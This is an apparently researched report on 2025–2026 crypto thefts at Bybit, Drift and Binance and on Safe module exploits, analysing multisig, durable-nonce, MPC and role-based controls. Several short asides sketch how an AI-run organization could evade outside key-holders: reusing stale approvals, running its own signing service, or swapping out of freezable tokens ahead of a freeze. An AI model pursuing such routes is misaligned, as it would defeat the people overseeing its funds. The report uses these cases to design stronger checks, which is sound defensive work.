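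A "guard", a separate contract that the wallet calls before and after each transaction, can apply broader rules and block transactions that break them. Bybit's wallet normally sent ether to the company's own addresses, so a guard that allowed only those recipients, and no delegatecalls, would have stopped both the actual theft and a plain transfer to the attackers. That list of recipients would have been much stricter than Liquid's, which included a service that paid out to the public.

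The Safe Foundation warns in its documentation that a faulty guard can lock the funds. An ordinary quorum of key-holders can also remove a guard, so attackers who control the key-holders' screens could trick them into removing it before the theft. A guard can prevent this with a timelock that blocks its removal unless the key-holders announced it some days earlier. The attackers' file was on Safe's server for two days, so a longer delay would have given Bybit a chance to notice the removal request. Guards also may not cover modules, which are add-on contracts that can spend without the key-holders' signatures.

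In April 2026 the Safe Foundation released a test version of Safenet, in which a group of validators checks Safe transactions before they can execute. Bankless lists five checks, which block unauthorized delegatecalls, limit upgrades to trusted contracts, and restrict which modules, guards and fallback handlers a wallet can install (fallback handlers are contracts that deal with requests the wallet does not recognize). The check on delegatecalls alone would have stopped the theft from Bybit, whatever Safe's page had shown.

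Not all six initial validators are independent of Safe, although The Block's *Non-custodial wallet provider Safe unveils security network* (2026) describes them as independent. One is Safe Labs, and another is Gnosis, the company that spun out Safe. The five checks also do not cover an ordinary payment to a thief's address. Unless the wallet has its own list of permitted recipients, catching such a payment still depends on a key-holder comparing the address shown on the device with a copy that did not come from the website.

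## Key-holders deceived over six months: Drift

The group that robbed Drift Protocol, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, first spent about six months getting to know its staff, whereas the Bybit thieves had their three signatures within two days of altering a web page. The Drift group obtained approvals from two key-holders who did not know what they were authorizing. It held the approvals until 1 April 2026, when it used them to take control of the exchange and empty its main vaults in about twelve minutes.

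Estimates of the loss rose over time. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana* (2026) appeared the day after the theft. A day later, BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reported $285.3 million in the account that received the withdrawals. Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users*, published about a month after the theft, puts the loss at $295.4 million.

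### What two approvals could do

Drift's customers could lend, borrow and trade with borrowed money. A five-member Security Council controlled the exchange's settings through Squads, a common multisig program on Solana. According to BlockSec, the council could appoint a new administrator, open markets, choose price feeds, change risk limits and raise the caps on withdrawals. Any two members could make these changes, which took effect immediately.

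A list of permitted recipients would have protected Bybit but not Drift, because Drift customers' withdrawals did not pass through the council. The attackers only had to change the rules for borrowing. In the preceding weeks they had created 750 million units of a token called CarbonVote Token (CVT) and traded it among their own accounts to give it a price of about $1. Once they controlled the administrator's role, they made Drift accept CVT as collateral and switched its price to a feed of their own. They also raised the withdrawal limits, twentyfold according to *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026). Then they deposited CVT and withdrew real assets against it in 31 withdrawals, all of which Drift's programs handled correctly under the new rules.

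### Six months of meetings

The fullest account of the campaign is Drift's statement of 5 April. In autumn 2025, several people approached Drift's contributors at a large cryptocurrency conference and introduced themselves as a quantitative trading firm. They understood the technology, had professional backgrounds that anyone could look up, and started a Telegram group after the first meeting. In December and January they opened a vault on Drift, filled in the usual form about their strategy, joined working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. In February and March, contributors met them again in person at several more conferences.

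The deposit was roughly a third of one percent of what the attackers later took. People vetting a new trading firm usually check whether it has staff, money and a plausible strategy, and this one appeared to have all three.

The supposed firm also shared links to its software, as real trading firms do. Drift suspects one contributor infected a computer by copying a code repository from the group, and says another downloaded the group's fake wallet app through TestFlight, Apple's service for unreleased apps. The repository may have exploited a known flaw in the code editors VS Code and Cursor that let hidden instructions run as soon as someone opened a folder. The group deleted its chats and malicious software just as the theft happened.

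Drift called these findings preliminary and did not say whether either contributor sat on the Security Council. It is also unclear how the attackers obtained the two approvals. According to Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, Drift said the approvals were unauthorized, suspected social engineering, and found no evidence of stolen seed phrases, the lists of words that can restore a wallet's keys. BlockSec thinks the members signed requests that the attackers had disguised. Eiderman's *Drift Protocol Hack using Solana Durable Nonces* agrees and compares the approvals to the blind signing at Bybit. But malware could also have obtained a signature from an unlocked wallet without the member noticing. A clearer display would help members spot disguised requests, but stopping the malware would require a separate signing device with a button that someone must press.

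Investigators have firmer evidence about who was behind the theft. Drift's April statement said that SEAL 911, a volunteer group that responds to cryptocurrency thefts, had "medium-high confidence" that the North Korean group that robbed Radiant Capital in 2024 was responsible. Mandiant had not yet reached a conclusion. Drift's recovery plan says Mandiant has since confirmed that the attackers were affiliated with North Korea. But SOLANA·HUB's *Drift posts recovery update* reports that Mandiant attributes the theft to a group it labels UNC6862, whereas it labels the Radiant attackers UNC4736. The link to North Korea is therefore better supported than the link to Radiant.

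Drift said the people who came to the conferences were not North Koreans. Michael Barnhart, a former Mandiant investigator, told The Record that three of them had been duped, although one seemed "a little bit more malicious". Nobody has publicly confirmed his account. If he is right, some of the people who deceived Drift may have believed they worked for a real trading firm, and even a skilled interviewer would have struggled to catch them lying.

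### Approvals that do not expire

Ordinary Solana signatures would have made it hard to keep the approvals for later. A transaction normally includes the hash of a recent block, and validators reject it once that block is about 150 blocks old, which takes 60 to 90 seconds. This expiry lets validators block duplicate payments by checking each new transaction against only those in the last 150 blocks.

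Durable nonces remove the deadline. A nonce here is a public value that makes a transaction unique, unlike the secret nonces in FROST. Solana's *Durable Nonces* describes the procedure:

1. Someone creates a nonce account, which stores a value and names an authority, the only key that can "advance" the nonce by replacing the value with a new one.
2. The signer puts the stored value where the recent hash would normally go and makes "advance the nonce" the transaction's first instruction.
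3. Whoever holds the signed transaction can submit it minutes or months later.
4. The network checks that the value still matches, replaces it and carries out the other instructions. The same transaction cannot run again because its value is now out of date.

The authority can cancel an unused transaction by advancing the nonce. According to Eiderman, anyone can create a nonce account and name someone else as its authority, and the attackers did this for the two council members. The members could presumably have cancelled their approvals at any time, but they did not know they had given any.

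A more careful attacker can remove even this option. The day after the Bybit theft, OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) warned that attackers could collect signatures on durable-nonce transactions and use them later. It advised teams to check that no signer had a nonce account. Chen's *Solana multisig security* later corrected this advice. A transaction can have several signers, and the attacker can supply the nonce account, so a signer who has never had one can still sign a transaction that doesn't expire.

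### From 23 March to 1 April

The following dates come from BlockSec, Protos, Choudhury and Drift. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Four nonce accounts appear, two linked to council members and two to the attackers |
| 27 March | Drift moves the council to a new multisig because a member is changing |
| 30 March | A nonce account appears for a member of the new council |
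| 1 April, about 16:05 | The attackers submit both approvals, a minute after Drift makes a test withdrawal from its insurance fund |
| 16:06 | The attackers make their first large withdrawal |
| About 16:18 | The attackers complete the last of 31 withdrawals |
| 18:00 | Drift warns the public of "unusual activity" |
| 18:31 | Drift pauses the exchange |

One member's transaction created and approved a proposal to hand over the administrator's role. The other member's transaction added the second approval and carried out the proposal. The transactions ran four slots, or about two seconds, apart, and neither member had to do anything that day.

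Holding back the approvals also kept them secret. Eiderman points out that if the attackers had submitted one member's approval as soon as they had it, the other four members could have seen the proposal on the ledger. Instead, the council had about two seconds to object.

The migration on 27 March cancelled the approvals the attackers had collected, because those applied to the old multisig. According to Blockaid's *$285M Gone*, only one of the five signers carried over. Yet within three days the attackers again had two approvals, at least one of which must have come from a new signer.

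The new keys did not end the danger because the attackers' access never depended on the old ones. They had the trust of Drift's staff and probably control of some staff computers, and they could use both to obtain new approvals. BlockSec suggests that the migration may have helped them, since council members expect unfamiliar administrative requests during a changeover. Drift had to detect the attackers before it could remove them, and its one public clue was the nonce accounts that named council members, which had been on the ledger since 23 March. Eiderman recommends watching for such accounts, though he expects many false alarms.

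In a threshold-signature wallet, changing the key-holders might not have cancelled the approvals. Resharing keeps the same key, so a complete signature from the old group remains valid until the transaction expires.

An AI-run organization could exploit long-lived signatures without malware. It could ask outside key-holders to approve a payment that looked reasonable at the time, then make the payment months later, when the reason for it no longer applied or the key-holders had left. To prevent this, each approval needs an expiry date that the organization cannot extend.

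### What a delay would have changed

Eiderman thinks that a third required approval or a 24-hour timelock could have saved Drift. The third approval might have helped less than the earlier calculations suggest, because they assumed only a 5% risk for each key-holder. If months of friendship hypothetically gave the attackers a 40% chance of deceiving each key-holder, they would get at least two approvals 66% of the time and at least three 32% of the time, so requiring a third would only halve the risk.

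A timelock gives the members who were not deceived time to act. With a 24-hour delay, the proposal to replace Drift's administrator would have been pending on the ledger from 16:05 on 1 April until 16:05 on 2 April. If the attackers had deceived only two members, the other three could have cancelled it.

They would have had to notice it first. Sky Mavis took six days to discover the Ronin theft. Drift issued its warning within two hours, but by then a large amount of money had visibly left the exchange, and a pending proposal would have been less noticeable. A change of administrator five days after a migration might also have looked like the final step of the handover. For the delay to help, there would therefore have had to be an automatic alert and someone able to say whether the change was genuine.

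If one member can veto any proposal, a single captured member can block every repair. But if a veto takes three votes, an attacker can prevent it by keeping one of the three honest members offline. The delay also has to apply to changes to the delay itself, or the attackers could first set it to zero.

It is not clear why Drift had no delay. Choudhury says that the migration removed an earlier one, "typically 24 to 72 hours", but Drift's timeline, as Protos reports it, gives only the change of member as the reason for the migration. Drift may have wanted to act quickly, since an exchange that lends against volatile assets can lose money within minutes if a price feed fails, and two people are easier to reach at night than three. By the earlier calculation, however, a council that needed three approvals would lack a quorum less than 1% of the time, so the lower threshold did little to improve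 availability.

If Drift had found a bug that let customers withdraw too much, it could not have waited 24 hours to stop them. The usual compromise is to allow protective actions at once and delay those that loosen controls. Two members could pause withdrawals or lower a limit immediately, while raising a limit, accepting new collateral or replacing the administrator would take a day. This would have delayed every step the attackers needed. However, customers with borrowed money could not close losing positions during a pause, and an attacker with two approvals could cause one on purpose.

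After the stolen money had left Drift, Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, held back two transfers of it until late July. At the prices in Drift's table of losses, these transfers were worth about $5.3 million, less than 2% of the total.

Drift has promised timelocks with real-time alerts, dedicated signing devices and a separate check of each transaction before anyone signs. It also plans to disable durable nonces for its signers and reveal their identities only to those who need to know. Keeping the signers' identities secret would make it harder for a fake trading firm to find them at a conference, but also harder for customers to check whether they are independent of one another. Drift could reduce this problem by letting an outside auditor verify their identities in confidence.

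### The proposal to remove durable nonces

Solana's developers are considering removing durable nonces for everyone. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) describes the proposal, SIMD-0723, which would require a recent block hash in every transaction and disable the instructions for creating and advancing nonces. The change would take effect no earlier than 5 May 2027, and only once a replacement was available. Users would have about six months to migrate.

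Durable nonces had already caused an outage in June 2022, when a bug in how Solana processed failed durable-nonce transactions stopped the network for about four and a half hours. CoinJournal's *Solana disables transaction feature to prevent future network outage* reports that the developers switched the feature off until they had repaired it. Eiderman describes another flaw that would have let an attacker steal any asset on Solana, but researchers found it before anyone exploited it.

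Companies that sign offline depend on durable nonces. They may keep a key on a computer with no network connection, so someone has to carry the transaction to it and back, which can take longer than 90 seconds. DFNS, a custody company, says durable nonces make this kind of signing possible on Solana. Getting approval from several people can also take too long, and Solana gives the example of a finance chief in Tokyo and a controller in New York. Eiderman's company, Utila, also lets customers sign an emergency withdrawal in advance so they can send it as soon as an exchange is in trouble.

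In *Extending the Solana signing window for institutional transactions*, Fireblocks argues that the mechanism itself is not a vulnerability. It gives its customers 15 minutes to sign by default, and up to two hours in special cases, and manages the nonce account itself so that the transaction then expires. This limit is sensible for honest customers, but it would not have restrained Drift's attackers, who used their own nonce accounts.

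Drift's council could have worked without durable nonces. A Squads proposal stays on the ledger while each member approves it in a separate transaction, so members in different time zones don't have to sign within the same minute. Without durable nonces, the attackers would have had to obtain both approvals at nearly the same time or leave a half-approved proposal where the other members could see it. They might still have obtained both approvals in time by using malware on both members' computers, so removing durable nonces would have made the theft harder but not impossible.

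The replacements Brooks names, Programmatic Signer and Vector, would move the handling of delayed approvals into programs on the blockchain, making each application responsible for cancelling old approvals. A program could require approvals to expire and let every signer withdraw theirs, but a poorly written one could accept approvals indefinitely and recreate the weakness that Drift's attackers used. In August 2026 the Solana Foundation (2026) still described Programmatic Signer as exploratory.

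## A split key behind one signing service: Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Drift's attackers had to obtain approvals from two council members, but the Binance thieves apparently acted without anyone's approval. Binance splits its wallet keys for threshold signing, which wallet companies usually call multi-party computation (MPC), and it has found no evidence that a private key leaked. The thieves instead reached the software that sends signing instructions to the machines holding the key shares.

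### How an exchange pays a withdrawal

An exchange keeps some of its customers' assets offline in "cold storage" and the rest in hot wallets, which stay online to pay withdrawals at any hour. There are too many payments for people to approve each one by hand. One Binance wallet on Ethereum, labelled Binance 14, had sent nearly 19 million transactions by the day of the theft.

A withdrawal typically goes as follows:

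1. A customer asks to send, for example, 0.5 bitcoin to a certain address. The exchange's application confirms the login and the customer's balance.
2. A policy check compares the request with the exchange's rules, such as a daily limit or a list of blocked addresses. Staff may review unusually large requests.
3. The signing service receives the approved transaction and passes it to the machines that hold the key shares.
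4. Enough of those machines jointly compute a signature.
5. The exchange broadcasts the signed transaction, and the blockchain moves the asset.

Someone who can send commands to the signing service may be able to get a payment signed without a customer request or a policy check. The blockchain would still accept the payment, because it verifies only the signature.

The signing threshold is the number of machines that must cooperate to compute a signature, not the number of people or departments that must agree to the payment. A routine withdrawal might need three machines out of five and no human approval. Tacl, Koepp and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *ChainIT Transaction Truth*, arguing that meeting an MPC threshold never substitutes for an organization's authority to pay. Their employer sells software for checking that authority, but the point still holds.

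In the earlier example with five key-holders, suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each machine and the same chance of compromising the signing service that instructs them all. If one machine held the whole key, the attacker would succeed 9.8% of the time, by compromising either that machine or the service. Splitting the key under a 3-of-5 quorum lowers this to 5.1%. Requiring all five machines lowers it only to 5.0%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the signing service.

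### From a job interview to the signing service

Binance published its first full account of the break-in on 3 November, and Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* quotes it at length. In June, an engineer who maintained Binance's wallet systems searched online for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names.

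In September they approached a different engineer through a genuine recruitment site. He had a video interview with a supposed human-resources officer and another with the "chief executive" of a company that did not exist. The interviewers then asked him to download a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognize.

On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers, one belonging to the engineer they had targeted in June and the other to a developer of wallet software. They found a token on the first engineer's computer. This stored credential let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a script against the signing service.

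Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) points out that Binance has not explained which function of the AI tool the attackers abused. If the tool could read files or run commands on many employees' computers, it would have given the attackers an obvious route between them, but this is a guess. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. An assessment of who can reach each key, like the one for Ronin and Multichain, should include such tools as well as administrators and cloud accounts.

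Requiring a second person to approve any new program that could reach the signing service might have made the deployment token less useful. But the attackers controlled three engineers' computers, two of them belonging to people who worked on the wallets, so a second approval from the same team might have come from a machine they already controlled. An approver in another department, with a separate device, would have been harder to reach.

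Most of this sequence comes from Binance's own account. Its first statement, a few hours after the theft, mentioned only one engineer's laptop. Later that day, the company reported further points of entry. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that Binance has since hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its procedures. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. North Korea denies this.

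Smaller exchanges had already lost money in a similar way. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, describes how an attacker took about $27 million across five blockchains from the exchange BigONE in July 2025. The attacker changed the logic of BigONE's back-end software without stealing its keys.

### Twenty minutes on ten blockchains

The transfers are public, and two cryptocurrency-tracing companies, TRM Labs and Elliptic, reconstructed them. TRM counts $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, Elliptic $6.43 billion across eleven, and Binance about $6.34 billion. The table follows the timeline in Crypto Valley Journal, which draws on both analyses.

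| Time (UTC) | Event on 29 and 30 October |
|---|---|
| About 16:00 | The attackers deploy a contract on Ethereum that can empty a wallet |
| 20:05–20:09 | Five wallets send 233.46 million XRP, worth about $296 million |
| After 20:10 | Wallets on Solana and Optimism send their funds |
| 20:20 | The Bitcoin wallet sends 18,270 bitcoins, worth about $1.47 billion |
| Around 20:20 | The Tron wallet sends 612.7 million USDT and 46.4 million TRX within two minutes |
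| 20:20:59 | The attackers submit 50 authorizations signed with the key of Binance 14 |
| 20:24:23 | They empty Binance 14 of about $2.5 billion |
| 20:41–23:56 | They repeatedly sweep up new deposits to Binance 14 |
| About 23:05 | Wallets on Avalanche and Polygon send their funds |
| 00:10 | Binance cancels the authorization on Binance 14 |

TRM concluded that the attackers had made Binance's signing system sign for them. One leaked key could not explain the pattern, because a second Ethereum wallet, Binance 16, has its own key and sent the attackers another $174 million directly. A flaw in one signing protocol would also be a poor explanation. Live Trading News' *Binance* quotes TRM as finding that wallets with different key types and signing schemes all "produced valid signatures for the attacker within about half an hour." Bitcoin and Solana use different signature schemes, so a fault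 like BitForge in a threshold ECDSA protocol would not have produced the signatures on Solana.

The attackers could have copied the key shares for every wallet, as the Chainflip thief probably did for two vaults three weeks later. Binance's statement that it found no evidence of a leaked key does not rule this out, since Safe also found nothing in its logs at first. But the attackers' method on Ethereum suggests they could get signatures only for a limited time or through a request system.

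### One signature for a whole account

An ordinary Ethereum account has a key but no code. Since an upgrade in May 2025, EIP-7702 has allowed such an account to delegate to a smart contract. The account's key signs an authorization whose main fields are the blockchain, the contract's address and the account's current nonce (its transaction counter). The account can then run that contract's code as if it were its own. This can be useful for combining several payments, but it gives the code unrestricted access to the account, much as the borrowed code had in Bybit's wallet.

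The authorization contains no recipient or amount. Anyone can submit it to the network, and it stays in force until the account signs another. With one valid signature, the attackers could therefore take everything in Binance 14 and whatever arrived afterwards.

The attackers prepared 50 authorizations because each one had to match the account's nonce exactly, and every customer withdrawal advanced that nonce. For example, if the nonce is 100 when the key signs, it might reach 134 before the authorization arrives, and an authorization for 100 would then fail. The 50 authorizations covered every value from 18,914,775 to 18,914,824, but only the 35th, for 18,914,809, took effect.

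Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, which relays Binance's report, says instead that the attackers submitted the 50 to manipulate the counter. TRM's explanation fits better with the fact that only one worked. It also suggests that the attackers did not hold the key, since with it they could have read the current counter and signed again whenever an attempt failed. According to Crypto Valley Journal, TRM also suspects that the attackers' access was brief or that they had to submit requests to another system.

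According to Protos, the delegation was mainly a convenience, because the attackers could already obtain signatures from Binance 14. It let them take 167,464 ether and 63 other tokens, including about 1.6 billion USDT, in a single transaction. Ordinary transfers would have required a separate transaction for each asset, each with the right nonce, while customers' withdrawals were using nonces from the same sequence.

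Binance 14 could also give instructions to a second Binance wallet, a smart account, and the attackers used this to take 823 million USDC. Splitting the second wallet's key into more shares would not have prevented the theft, because the transfer did not require a signature from that key.

### Cancelling an authorization with a split key

Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop the attackers from sweeping Binance 14. Binance explains in a report, quoted in Mediafax's *Binance explică cum s-a produs atacul cibernetic „extrem de sofisticat”*, that the malicious authorizations were on the blockchain and worked independently of its withdrawal system. It had to sign a new authorization to end the delegation, which it did nearly four hours after the attackers' authorization.

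Binance says its MPC wallet made revoking the permission harder, because no one had a single private key that could do it immediately. Binance had to design and carry out a special procedure. This is a drawback of dividing a key, and it would be worse for an owner whose key-holders are spread across companies or time zones.

Still, the split key probably doesn't explain most of the delay. The same wallet had produced 50 authorizations for the attackers, and machines can compute a threshold signature in seconds. Binance may have shut down the normal signing service or stopped trusting it, and it evidently had no procedure ready for this case. TRM advises exchanges to prepare and test such a procedure. The key-holders could also agree beforehand to always sign a cancellation, since a cancellation can only remove a contract's power over the account.

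A faster cancellation would have protected later deposits but not the $2.5 billion, which left 3 minutes and 24 seconds after the delegation took effect. The last unauthorized transfer from Binance 14 was 2,961.9 ether, worth roughly $6.6 million at that evening's prices.

The delegation also doesn't explain the transfers on Avalanche and Polygon at about 23:05, which used ordinary signatures, according to TRM. Either the attackers had collected those signatures earlier, or they could still get Binance's system to sign three hours after the theft began. The published accounts don't settle which. Turning off the signing machines would stop attackers who still needed to request signatures, but if they already held finished ones, stopping them would require moving the money or using up the nonces.

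### Limits in the application and limits at the signer

Binance has not published where its key shares were stored or which limits its signers enforced. The attackers may have evaded a limit or faced none. Binance has said that the transfers did not go through the normal withdrawal process, so limits that existed only in that process could not have stopped them.

An exchange can instead have each signer independently check every transaction before using its key share. The following comparison assumes a 3-of-5 quorum of such signers.

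| Where the exchange enforces the limit | Attacker submits false withdrawals through the application | Attacker sends requests straight to the signers | Attacker changes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application | The limit applies | The limit has no effect | One change is enough |
| The signing service | The limit applies | The limit has no effect | One change is enough |
| Each signer | The limit applies | The limit applies | The attacker must change three signers |

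The last cell depends on separate control of the signers. If one deployment token can install new software on all five, one change is again enough. The owner of the exchange could give the signers to different teams or outside companies, with no shared right to update them. Each signer also needs to receive the whole transaction, not just its hash, as Liquid's hardware modules did.

A spending limit also has to work when different signers approve different payments. Suppose each of the five signers allows 300 bitcoins a day but counts only the payments it signs. Each payment needs three signers, so an attacker who rotates among them could take 500 bitcoins a day (five times 300, divided by three). To keep the total at 300, the signers can share records of what they have signed, or the owner can set each signer's limit at 180 bitcoins, three fifths of the intended total.

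The harder problem is choosing a limit that customers would accept. The Block's *Binance* reports that customers withdrew $4.65 billion in the nine and a half hours after withdrawals reopened on 1 November, or about $490 million an hour. If the signers had enforced even this rate across all wallets, the attackers could have taken only about $160 million in 20 minutes and would have needed 13 hours to take the full amount. Withdrawals had been paused for several days before the reopening, so a limit for normal days could presumably be much lower. Payments above the limit could wait for a person to review them.

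A limit on amounts would have missed the delegation, however, because an EIP-7702 authorization contains no amount, and a signer that added up payments would count it as zero. TRM recommends that exchanges reject these authorizations unless they expect them, and treat a request for many authorizations with consecutive nonces as a sign of a break-in. More generally, a signer should refuse any type of transaction that its rules do not cover. TRM also recommends separate signing systems for different blockchains and types of wallet. This would have prevented one intrusion from reaching all ten chains if the systems had no common administrator.

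These measures cannot show whether a customer asked for a payment. If the signer checks the exchange's database, an attacker who can write to that database could get it to approve a false request, much as Liquid's modules accepted false coins on its ledger. The signer could instead require the customer to sign a confirmation on their own device, though many customers would find this inconvenient and some would lose the device.

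Four months before the theft, Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a study published by Japan's financial regulator, described thefts that abused legitimate signing processes without stealing keys. It recommended extra approvals, usage limits and automatic suspension for exchanges that depend on outside suppliers. The advice applies equally to a signing service that an exchange runs itself.

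The balance of a hot wallet also limits how much a thief can take from it, and software can raise that limit only if it can refill the wallet. According to The Block, Binance still held $134.6 billion in reserves on public blockchains after the theft. Keeping less in the hot wallets would have reduced the loss but required more frequent transfers from cold storage. If the signing service could order those transfers, keeping the hot wallets separate from cold storage would achieve little.

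An AI-run organization might operate its own signing service, which could put it in the same position as Binance's attackers without a break-in. If five outside companies held shares of its key but their machines signed whatever the service sent, they would protect the key from thieves but wouldn't limit how the organization spent its money. Each company would need to set its own payment limits and have its own staff approve any payment above them.

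### Freezes by token issuers

Much of the money that the quorum failed to protect was in tokens whose issuers could freeze them. Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC) can each block an address from moving their tokens. They don't need the owner's signature, and a thief who controls every key to the address cannot override them. The issuer is therefore a check outside the quorum, as Circle was when it kept three wallets frozen after the Multichain theft.

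Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in USDT, and Circle froze more than $800 million in USDC. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* quotes TRM's estimate of $2.67 billion in frozen stablecoins, also including tokens from Ripple and World Liberty Financial. By 3 November, Binance put the total frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* notes that a freeze does not automatically return the money to Binance or its customers.

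Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them in a private wallet on their own blockchains. Ether on other networks can sometimes be frozen, as when the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, froze 8,426 ether. TRM estimated that the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether that nobody could freeze. Elliptic's figure of $3.21 billion also includes XRP and TRX.

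The first freezes came about an hour after the theft began. By then the attackers had converted about $786 million in stablecoins into ether and TRX. According to Elliptic, they exchanged 434 million USDT for 160,451 ether and accepted prices 12 to 26% worse than the market price, presumably because they expected a freeze. They also deposited 59.9 million USDT in Aave, a lending service, and borrowed 19,762 ether against it. Tether could no longer freeze that USDT without affecting Aave's other customers, and the attackers kept the ether.

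Courts can extend a freeze to companies that hold stolen assets for others. UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack* reports that an Abu Dhabi court granted Binance a worldwide freezing order, and was due to consider on 1 December whether 18 companies should hand over the assets they had frozen. The order cannot block transfers from the attackers' own wallets. By 20 November at least $247 million had passed through CoinJoin, which mixes several people's bitcoins in one transaction to make them harder to trace. About $2.35 billion remained in wallets that Elliptic linked to the theft.

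An issuer could likewise stop an AI-run organization from spending USDT or USDC, even if the organization had captured a quorum of key-holders. But the issuer would need to know something was wrong, and would have its own reasons for acting or refusing. The organization could also avoid a freeze by buying bitcoin or ether beforehand, and it wouldn't have to rush or lose money on the exchange rate as the thieves did. Outside key-holders who want to keep the issuer as a last resort need to treat a swap out of freezable tokens as seriously as a payment to a stranger, even when the assets stay in the organization's own wallet.

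## Spending rights outside the quorum: Safe modules and wallets for AI agents

Tether and Circle can block a transfer that a quorum has approved. Many wallets also let some transfers go through without the quorum's approval. The owners usually set this up themselves, because some payments are too small and too frequent for several people to approve.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, make many small payments. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame, 2026) draws on a sample of 26,653 USDC payments on Base, Coinbase's network built on Ethereum. Most were for web services that charge per request, and the median was about half a cent. An agent that made 300 payments of that size would spend $1.65 a day. If three key-holders each took a minute to check every payment, they would spend a combined 15 hours a day on it. They therefore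 let the agent pay without their approval, and the safety of their funds depends on how much it can do alone.

### Modules and roles

A Safe like Bybit's can have modules, add-on contracts that act without the key-holders' signatures. They work as follows:

1. The key-holders sign a transaction that adds the module's address to a list in the wallet.
2. Later, someone calls the module, which sends the wallet an instruction, such as a payment of 100 USDC to a certain address.
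3. The wallet checks only that the instruction came from a module on its list, then carries it out.

The quorum approves the module once. After that, the module's code determines who can use it and for what. OpenZeppelin's *Backdooring Gnosis Safe Multisig wallets* warns that a module can have more power than the wallet's owners, and shows how whoever deploys a Safe can plant one during setup. Safes created through the official apps were not exposed to this attack. An outside key-holder who joins a wallet created by an AI-run organization should still read the wallet's list of modules before relying on the signature threshold.

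The Zodiac Roles module is a well-known way to keep such an exception narrow. The key-holders define a role, which lists the contracts its members can call, the functions they can use and the values they can enter. For example, a role might allow USDC transfers to three suppliers, up to $10,000 a day. A member sends a transaction to the module, which passes it to the wallet only if it fits the role.

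The organization behind the Ethereum Name Service, which sells readable names for blockchain addresses, uses the module for its endowment. According to ENS DAO's *[EP 5.12] [Executable] Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*, an outside manager, karpatkey, can carry out only transactions that fit a policy the members voted on. The proposal asked members to add trading on one exchange and remove outdated permissions. By contrast, Sky Mavis never removed its outdated permission to use Axie DAO's validator.

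A role reduces the effective threshold to one within the role's limits. In the earlier example with five key-holders, an attacker had a 0.12% chance of compromising three of them. If the wallet also has a role controlled by a single key, and that key has the same 5% risk of compromise as each of the other five, the attacker has a 5.1% chance of taking the assets that role can access.

### Thefts through modules in 2026

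On 25 May 2026 an attacker took about $3 million in roughly two hours from at least 86 Safes on Ethereum and Base, all of which had enabled a third-party module called SquidRouterModule. CryptoNinjas' *$3.2M Vanishes in 2 Hours* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid traced the theft to a probable flaw in one of the module's functions, which let the attacker pose as someone the owners had authorized.

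Squid, a service for moving assets between blockchains, said it had not made SquidRouterModule, despite the name, and that the module treated a fixed string of text as proof of authority. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *SquidRouterModule, unrelated to Squid Router, exploited for $3.2 million* gives the same cause and adds that anyone could copy the string from the module's public code.

The attacker then made each wallet buy a nearly worthless token from trading pools the attacker had set up, and kept the assets the wallets paid with.

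The technical cause is fairly clear, but why 86 wallets had the module is less clear. Rahul Rumalla, chief executive of Safe Labs, said preliminary findings suggested that the owners did not run these wallets through Safe's own apps. He also said Blockaid had already classified the module as malicious and that Safe Shield, the warning system described earlier, included it. If he is right on both points, the warning was in an app the victims weren't using. The published accounts don't establish whether the weakness was a mistake, or whether the owners knew that Squid had nothing to do with the module.

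A similar failure followed in October. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Safe nuevamente bajo ataque pierde 305.000 dólares en criptoactivos* that two Safes lost 114.09 ether because another external module accepted instructions from any caller.

The Roles module has also had a flaw. On 1 June, attackers took $1.5 million from customers of Gnosis Pay, a payment card that draws on its users' Safes. Youngman's *Post-Mortem* (2026) attributes the theft to a vulnerability in the Roles module and the Delay module, a related add-on. Gnosis covered the losses. Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026) lists the affected versions as Roles 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 and Delay 1.1.0. A wallet using these versions could be at risk even if its policy was well written, because the flaw was in the program that enforced the policy.

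On 16 November, someone used a Roles module to take about $6.45 million, mostly in USDC and the related token syrupUSDC, from a Safe whose owner remains unidentified. The money left in a single transaction, according to a Cointelegraph report summarized in Basis Desk's *Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M via Compromised Key* (2026). Zodiac's co-founder Johannes Moormann said that the transaction came from the key of a long-standing role member, and that the module checked the transaction against the wallet's policy, which permitted it.

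CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) is more cautious about the cause. It reports that Specter, an analyst who traces cryptocurrency, described the role as "compromised or misconfigured". Moormann had an interest in clearing his software of blame, though he said that Zodiac had not configured this wallet or held its keys. The reports don't explain how an attacker might have obtained the key, and they don't rule out misuse by the member.

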